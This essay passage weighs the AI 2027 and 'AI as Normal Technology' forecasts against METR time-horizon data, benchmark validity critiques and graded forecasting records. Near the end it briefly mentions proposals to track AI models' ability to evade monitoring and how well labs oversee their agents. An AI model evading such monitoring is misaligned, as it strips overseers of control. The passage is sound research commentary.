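### Why agreement makes the dispute harder to settle

The two sides expected similar things in the next few years, so they could support the same laws. But this similarity also meant that those years would provide little evidence about which side was right. The tournament's early scores were inconclusive for the same reason.

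Strong AGI before 2029 is a partial exception. Suppose a follower of Kokotajlo gives it a 40% chance and a follower of Narayanan gives it 1%. Its arrival would favour the first view by 40 to 1, but its absence would favour the second by only 0.99/0.60, or 1.65 to 1. Reaching 2029 without strong AGI would therefore be only weak evidence against the AI 2027 view, although many people would probably take it as a refutation.

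One reader of the Asterisk essay asked what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The essay doesn't list any, but it calls for metrics that would distinguish the two futures before they arrive, and the co-authors wrote that they were working on some together. Narayanan and Kapoor also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a system that warns when agents cross a threshold for large effects in some field. They consider crossing such thresholds necessary for those effects but not always sufficient. If agents crossed one and little changed, that would support the idea that the obstacles lie outside the agents themselves.

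Other researchers have tried to measure self-improvement directly. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or designing a model. Each task has a working baseline and a best possible score, and a hidden test measures how much of the gap between them an AI agent closes. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. But the best possible score can be a perfect result, such as zero error, so 29.7% doesn't show how the agents compare with human researchers. The benchmark also tests only whether AI can take over AI research, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect outside bottlenecks even if it could.

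### Mathematics in 2026 and the word "independently"

The co-authors jointly forecast that in early 2029, AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science", but within a year this looked doubtful. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems in mathematics, 63% of them full solutions. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count at least three as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In November, AI systems helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

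Whether the forecast has failed depends mainly on what "independently" means. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Frank (2026) points out that people gave the machines the problems and the history of earlier work on them. VentureBeat adds that humans still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. If discovery includes choosing the question, the forecast could still come true. But a doctoral student whose supervisor suggests a problem and a reading list gets full credit for solving it. By that standard, the forecast failed more than two years early, since AI is unlikely to lose the ability by 2029.

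"Science" is ambiguous too. It could mean only work that a computer can check, such as a proof, or it could also include work such as testing a new drug on patients. The co-authors wrote no resolution criteria, so each reader has to decide what counts.

Both sides made the forecast, so its failure would count against both, and more heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor if they held it more firmly. The forecast was about what AI would be able to do, so they could not defend it by repeating what they said after GPT-5, that their thesis is about slow effects and not slow capabilities.

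### Kokotajlo's team grades itself

Kokotajlo's method is to write down a detailed trajectory, then check whether events are roughly following it and estimate how fast they are moving by comparison. His team regularly does this with AI 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave an estimate of 70% to 90% as of August 2026. They also reported that, contrary to the scenario, China's government had apparently not consolidated the country's AI projects and leading American companies were less secure than assumed. Their biggest error was about how prominent AI would become in the public's mind, though they wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure of it.

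The team has moved its forecasts later and then earlier. Between April and November 2025, its members pushed their medians for strong AGI back by two to four years. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, after coding agents improved faster than expected. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had studied the team's models and expected slower progress, says the team moved towards FutureSearch's view during 2025 and then "snapped back".

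In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In the next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will likely arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

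They call METR's report the biggest reason for the change, so its weaknesses matter. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic's reason was that the details might help competitors. The kind of openness both sides asked for in their joint essay would have made the estimate easier to check.

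How much AI speeds up research is also very hard to measure. The AI Futures Project has admitted that AI 2027 overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, which arguably made later grades unfairly harsh. In August, the speed-up was well behind the scenario, and in November it was ahead. Some of that change is probably real, but it is large for three months.

Narayanan and Kapoor can find some support in the same developments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If progress has only doubled, then writing code was never the main constraint, or much of the extra code adds little. The joint essay predicted that automating part of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so", though the co-authors didn't say whether a doubling would count as dramatic.

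The November update makes the dispute easier to test, because at the workshop the two sides expected the same near future. Suppose a follower of Narayanan gives a 1% chance to AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. If it arrives by then, the result will favour Kokotajlo's team by between 35 and 65 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour the follower by between 1.5 and 2.8 to 1. That is still modest evidence, but the answer will be known by the end of 2027. The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a long pause would make them impossible to score, though Anthropic's six-week delay in training is unlikely to matter much.

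### Kapoor and Narayanan restate their case

On 10 November 2026, the day Kokotajlo's team published its update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and summarised their current views in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They chart views of AI on two axes, which show how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society and how seriously the person takes the bottlenecks to that transformation.

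Some people expect superintelligence to overcome all bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to slow AI down for the same reason. At the opposite extreme are people who want technology to fit existing institutions, which they treat as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. They would answer the claim that AI will cure nearly all diseases by pointing out that clinical trials take years, and then ask how to make trials faster.

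Their core claim is still that human and organisational change will set the pace more than capabilities do. In 2025 they said they didn't discuss self-improvement much, but measuring progress towards it now comes first on their research agenda. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see "a growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as many coding problems, and open-ended ones. In their own test, AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models.

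This disagreement is more useful than the one about booking flights. If agents start to produce papers that reviewers accept, Kapoor and colleagues will have one less reason to doubt forecasts of explosive progress. Kokotajlo's team will have to explain why agents still can't do research without supervision if that remains true while their scores on verifiable tasks keep rising.

### Can a worldview lose?

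The two groups disagree mainly about what causes what, which seems typical of disputes about AI risk. The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, covers 493 episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions and premises, and a third merged their answers. The models then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and classified the conclusions as truly contradictory in 82% of them.

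Koçak and colleagues compared the root disagreements with the mix of premises in the arguments to find out whether causes and forecasts were especially divisive or just common topics.

| Type of premise | Share expected from the mix of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

Values and definitions played a larger part when guests discussed whether AI companions are good for people, though that sample was too small to be sure. The difference is some evidence that the models weren't labelling everything a causal dispute.

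Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. That shows the models reported what guests said, but deciding what two people fundamentally disagree about is harder. Most of the paired guests never debated each other, and a short conversation might have cleared up some of the contradictions or revealed new ones. Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support because it didn't find a moral conflict either. But it left most of the disagreement unexplained, and Rosenberg and colleagues attributed the unexplained part to worldview.

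Narayanan and Kapoor call their own position a worldview, by which they mean a tight bundle of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence that reinforce one another. They say theirs seems almost tautological to people who share it. One objection is that such a worldview can accommodate any result. A reader of AI as Normal Technology asked what would refute the thesis if fast and slow adoption, and large and small harms, can all count as normal. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, makes a similar complaint about an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI, an outcome that stretches the meaning of "normal".

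*AI as Normal Technology* is open to refutation, though much of the decisive evidence could take years to arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that strong AGI within a decade would count against their view, and that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. If they are wrong, they have said, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". Their original essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. When Kokotajlo's team asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, they decline to offer a scenario, because they think people's choices could lead to radically different futures.

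Kokotajlo's team can also accommodate a lot of unexpected evidence. It counted progress at about 75% of the speed its scenario predicted as roughly on track, and when METR's estimate in November differed from what its model predicted, it moved its forecasts earlier without reaching a firm view of what was wrong with the model. A good forecaster should respond to surprises, and this team publishes its probabilities and its mistakes, so outsiders can see what changed. It has also made a forecast that can fail soon. The whole team called it likely that, if companies don't slow down, at least one of them would rather rely on AI than on its human researchers by the end of 2027. If that happens, Narayanan and Kapoor could still wait to see how quickly the rest of the world changes.

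## A shared benchmark: METR's time horizon

Kokotajlo's team and its critics keep coming back to the same chart from the evaluator METR, which shows how long a software task each new model can complete. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called the benchmark behind the chart the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Kapoor has welcomed METR's latest additions to its tests. If both sides use the same measurement, they can at least start from the same facts about what AI can do now.

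### How METR builds the measure

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Writing a program to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

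METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used researchers' estimates. AI models then attempted each task about eight times without human help, and METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure.

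The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from nearly certain success on very short tasks to nearly certain failure on very long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task of length $t$, and the slope $\beta$ measures how quickly that chance falls with each doubling of task length. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon.

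Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.7. Its 80% horizon is the length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

$$0.7 \times \log_2\frac{4}{t} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

This gives $\log_2(4/t) \approx 1.98$, and $t$ is about 1 hour. The same curve gives these chances:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
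| 16 hours | 20% |

Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For the invented model, the 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could make the result unreliable.

People often misread the measure. The four hours in a 4-hour horizon are how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every 4-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

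### What the chart has settled

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) revised METR's task suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks.

| METR's results | Tasks | Longest 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | About 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | About 7 months, since 2019 |
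| January 2026 | 228 | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.3 months, since 2023 |
| November 2026 | New, harder tasks with checkable answers | Up to 27 hours | About 3.6 months |

The chart is good evidence against the claim that GPT-5 showed AI progress had hit a plateau in August 2025. On the revised tasks, OpenAI's o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes and GPT-5, released 113 days later, has one of 214 minutes. That is 1.77 times as long, close to the 1.82 times predicted by a doubling every 131 days (the 4.3 months in the table). The close match is partly luck, because the margin of error for GPT-5 runs from about two hours to eight.

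Critics of the benchmark mostly don't dispute the exponential growth. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and said explicitly that they were not challenging the growth. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

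The reason is that if all of METR's human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon is too, but the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. An error that grows with task length is more of a problem. Suppose the 10-minute tasks are right but the 10-hour tasks should count as 5 hours. If horizons seem to have grown from 10 minutes to 10 hours, they have doubled 4.9 times instead of 5.9, so the true doubling time is about 20% longer than it appears. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

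The size of the acceleration is less certain, because the doubling times in the table cover different years and tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the two estimates used mostly the same models. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, so the new tasks probably don't explain all of the change. The difference matters a lot for planning, because a horizon that doubles every 7 months grows about threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold.

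### Running out of hard tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models do so well that their scores no longer show which is better. Leading models have solved nearly all of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A model that could only just solve all of them would score 100%, the same as a model that could solve far harder ones.

Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon partly because individual benchmarks saturate quickly. A horizon has no maximum, since METR can always add longer tasks. But somebody has to invent those tasks and pay skilled people to spend days on them. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five of them.

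Suppose a model's true horizon is 16 hours and METR has ten tasks of that length. The model should pass about five, but by chance alone the number will fall anywhere from three to seven about nine times in ten. With a slope of 0.7, three passes imply a horizon of 7 hours and seven passes imply 37 hours. Shorter tasks do little to narrow the estimate because a model this strong passes nearly all of them.

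Real estimates have been about this imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The new tasks from November eased the problem, but measurement is still getting harder, as METR admits in the title of its post. Evaluators can fill the gap with other kinds of evidence. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on verifiable tasks mainly because of one test, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. That judgment may well be sound, but outsiders can't recalculate it from public data as they can with the chart.

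### Does it measure what people think it measures?

Most people who share the chart take it to show how good AI is at software work, or at work in general. Whether it shows that is a question of construct validity.

Nguyen and Fithian break this into five questions. Are the tasks representative of real ones? Can one difficulty number per task and one ability number per AI describe the results well? Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and has METR measured it properly? Does human time predict whether an AI will succeed? And do equal jumps in the horizon mean equal gains in ability?

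They assume the answer to the first three questions is yes and test the last two. How long a task takes humans predicts AI success well over the whole range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are about as hard for AI as shorter ones. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both jumps are tenfold and look the same on the chart. Among longer tasks, there could be another range where difficulty barely rises with length, or one where it rises unusually fast.

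Nguyen and Fithian's model also estimates each AI's ability on a separate scale. After rescaling, those estimates almost exactly matched METR's horizons. So the chart seems to track something real, though the hours on its axis deserve less trust than the upward trend. Lewis (2026) is more sceptical. He argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can rank models but may not show how much better one is than another. If they don't, they can't show whether progress is speeding up either.

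The most common complaint about METR's tasks is that they are too clean. Unlike most jobs, they have complete instructions and a success criterion that a computer can check. METR agrees that this matters. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But models were improving at a similar rate on both groups. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects AI to remain unable to do messy work, as long as METR's messier tasks resemble messy real work, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their suite differs from real work in several ways.

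In November, METR added tasks that call for more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The results did not surprise Kapoor, and they support his view that progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to open-ended ones. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

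Choosing different humans would also change the numbers. METR's testers come to each task with little background, like new hires. On some real tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that counts as two hours on the chart might therefore take someone who knows the project between 7 and 24 minutes. METR advises readers to think of the horizon as what a newcomer could do.

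METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to fields outside software, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The method may not work at all in some fields. For example, METR found that on tasks that involve understanding videos, how long a task takes humans was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed.

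Evidence from real workplaces suggests shorter time horizons than the chart does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with horizons extrapolated from another capability index, not measured by METR. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If OpenAI's figure reflects the working time of staff who know the code, the difference in speed between newcomers and maintainers could also account for a factor of 5 to 18. But Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones between June and October, and a fixed difference between newcomers and insiders can't explain a widening gap.

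METR's research on productivity points the same way, at least for older models. It found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19%, according to the summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Around that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a time horizon of an hour on METR's tasks. A model could complete half of its hour-long tasks by itself and still slow down an expert who had to check and repair its work. The 19% figure is a reason to measure productivity separately from time horizons, but it doesn't estimate AI's effect on developers today, because the models of late 2026 are far stronger.

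### What a score would have to mean

These measurements don't show how dangerous a model with a 27-hour horizon is. The original paper came closest to linking horizons with risk when it chose a month of work (167 hours) as a milestone. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that AI capable of month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, would transform society and perhaps be able to cause catastrophic harm. A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and an expert who puts it at 20% could both accept that claim.

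The 50% success rate is also a convention, and some dangers call for a different rate. Lewis points out that for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate at all would be transformative. A low success rate can also be enough for an attack. A hacker who makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 92% chance ($1 - 0.95^{50}$) of succeeding at least once. Retrying may help less in practice. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI repeated one of METR's tasks, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

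A score bears on the dispute about risk only if people agree what it implies before they see it. They could state how each possible result would change their estimates, as participants in the adversarial collaboration did for one possible finding by METR. Or they could agree on what to do at each score, which is probably easier because people with very different P(doom)s can support the same precaution.

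Many AI companies' safety frameworks take the second approach by setting capability thresholds in advance. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is a model's ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or nuclear weapons. To test for something like this, a developer can ask novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed. This test is much closer to actual harm than a time horizon is, because it measures how much the model adds to what a would-be attacker can already do.

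Naming a threshold in advance doesn't help much if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for AI that fits two years of progress into one. METR's November estimate of the company's speedup, about 1.3 to 3 times, doesn't measure exactly the same thing, but a range that wide would let people argue for either answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

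OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using a much more precise number, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

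*Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, summarises the objections to using loss as a measure. Loss doesn't capture what a model learns during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. Companies can also shift the number by changing how they train or test a model. A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The table compares loss with a capability index that Anthropic uses, on which higher is better.

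| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. This is a strong argument against using loss alone, though Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements.

Kaplan wants companies to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two bear more directly on the fear of losing control than general capability does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already published figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents. Companies would still have to agree on how much oversight is enough to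 turn such figures into a limit, and a sceptic and a worried expert are likely to give different answers.

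## Scoring forecasts of AI progress, by people and by AI systems

Shared benchmarks also let people check old predictions. Since early 2025, experts, superforecasters, company leaders and members of the public have made many forecasts of AI's test scores, sales and discoveries by specific dates. By late 2026, enough of those dates had passed to show who had anticipated the progress.

### Who saw it coming?

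In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with his own forecasts and those of all four groups. In March 2025, Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the industry's hype. He now thinks he was too cautious.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
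|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
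| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who assumed that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

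The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers with papers at top conferences forecast when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who expected such progress, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

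Todd blames two mistakes for forecasting slower progress than occurred. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is exponential, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

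Odds show progress better than percentages when scores approach 100%. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% a year later and 94% by September 2026. The odds of solving a problem doubled about five times in the first period and four and a half times in the second, which is fairly steady progress. In percentage points, the same scores appear to jump suddenly from near zero.

Some forecasters predicted it correctly. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of the AI Digest newsletter and its posts on X, forecast what would happen in 2025.

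| By the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
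| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters expected FrontierMath scores of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, answering months later, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. "Almost everyone" therefore leaves out a group that was close to right. This group was also unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

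The forecasters did less well on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected public concern to grow much more than it did. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised three of these ratings, and the median forecasts that it would do so were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make biological and similar weapons. Those medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much.

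### Intervals that are too narrow

Forecasters can also be wrong about how much they know. In late 2024, Nicholas Carlini, who later drafted the joint statement on AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many, he asked for a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat.

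Carlini (2025) plotted the ranges and found that at least half of them will miss the result in 2027, whatever it is, although any respondent could have guaranteed being right by answering "0% to 100%". A well-calibrated group might miss this often on one surprising question, but only about a tenth of its ranges should miss over many questions. Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey, among people who expected AI to take everyone's job as well as those who considered it a fad.

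Some ranges were probably wrong on the day people wrote them. A few respondents were 90% sure that AI would still be in the bottom half of contestants in 2027, even though Carlini thought an existing model was already in the top half. By contrast, on the question about deaths and damage caused by AI, people who allowed for a million deaths or a trillion dollars in damage also seemed to allow for none. Carlini's readers are not a representative sample, and as of February 2025 he had not graded any answers.

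### LEAP's forecasters raise their sights

If forecasters keep underestimating progress, they should eventually expect more of it. In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first wave about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

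| Average expected level for 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved the most and nearly caught up with the experts. But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% moved down by more than one level.

The same survey asked about AGI, which LEAP defined as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most LEAP panellists would agree this century that AGI exists and, assuming they do, gave 2050 as the median date. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, with even odds reached some time in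 the late 2050s. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart was an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median forecast.

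The longer-range answers suggest that experts expected progress to slow sharply. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so these two medians imply a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years, whereas METR had been measuring doublings every few months. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other, and a slowdown is possible, but the recent record showed no sign of one that large. The superforecasters' date was 2028, which still implies a doubling time at least two or three times as long as METR's.

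### What a good score is worth

Todd chose which forecasts to present, and a different choice can reverse the conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades 12 public predictions about AI that it describes as the loudest. By mid-August, five had been settled, and four of those were wrong because AI progressed more slowly than predicted. Elon Musk, for instance, had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman had said that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

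These results conflict with Todd's less than they seem to. The Ledger tracks famous people's boldest claims, while Todd relied heavily on what large panels expected. Pass-or-fail grading also treats a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. In Todd's defence, other people wrote the LEAP questions before anyone knew the answers. He also reports his own failures, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that now looks too high.

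The results also aren't independent, which is a harder problem. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons all rose because the fast trend since 2024 continued. Being right or wrong about that trend would have made a forecaster right or wrong on all three, so the table holds much less evidence than its number of rows suggests.

The list also consists mostly of capability forecasts. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. A follower of Narayanan and Kapoor could read the whole record as support for the view that capabilities advance quickly while society changes slowly, but revenue fits that view less well. Even AI 2027, one of the most aggressive scenarios, projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Customers were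 paying for AI sooner than the scenario assumed, although capabilities, by its own team's grading, had advanced more slowly.

The AI Digest survey provides a more direct reason for caution about using benchmark forecasts to judge which camp is right. Epoch AI compared people who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 with people who expected it later and found that their forecasts were about equally accurate, with the later group slightly but not significantly better. Someone can expect high benchmark scores and still think AI is decades from replacing workers if they doubt that the scores mean much.

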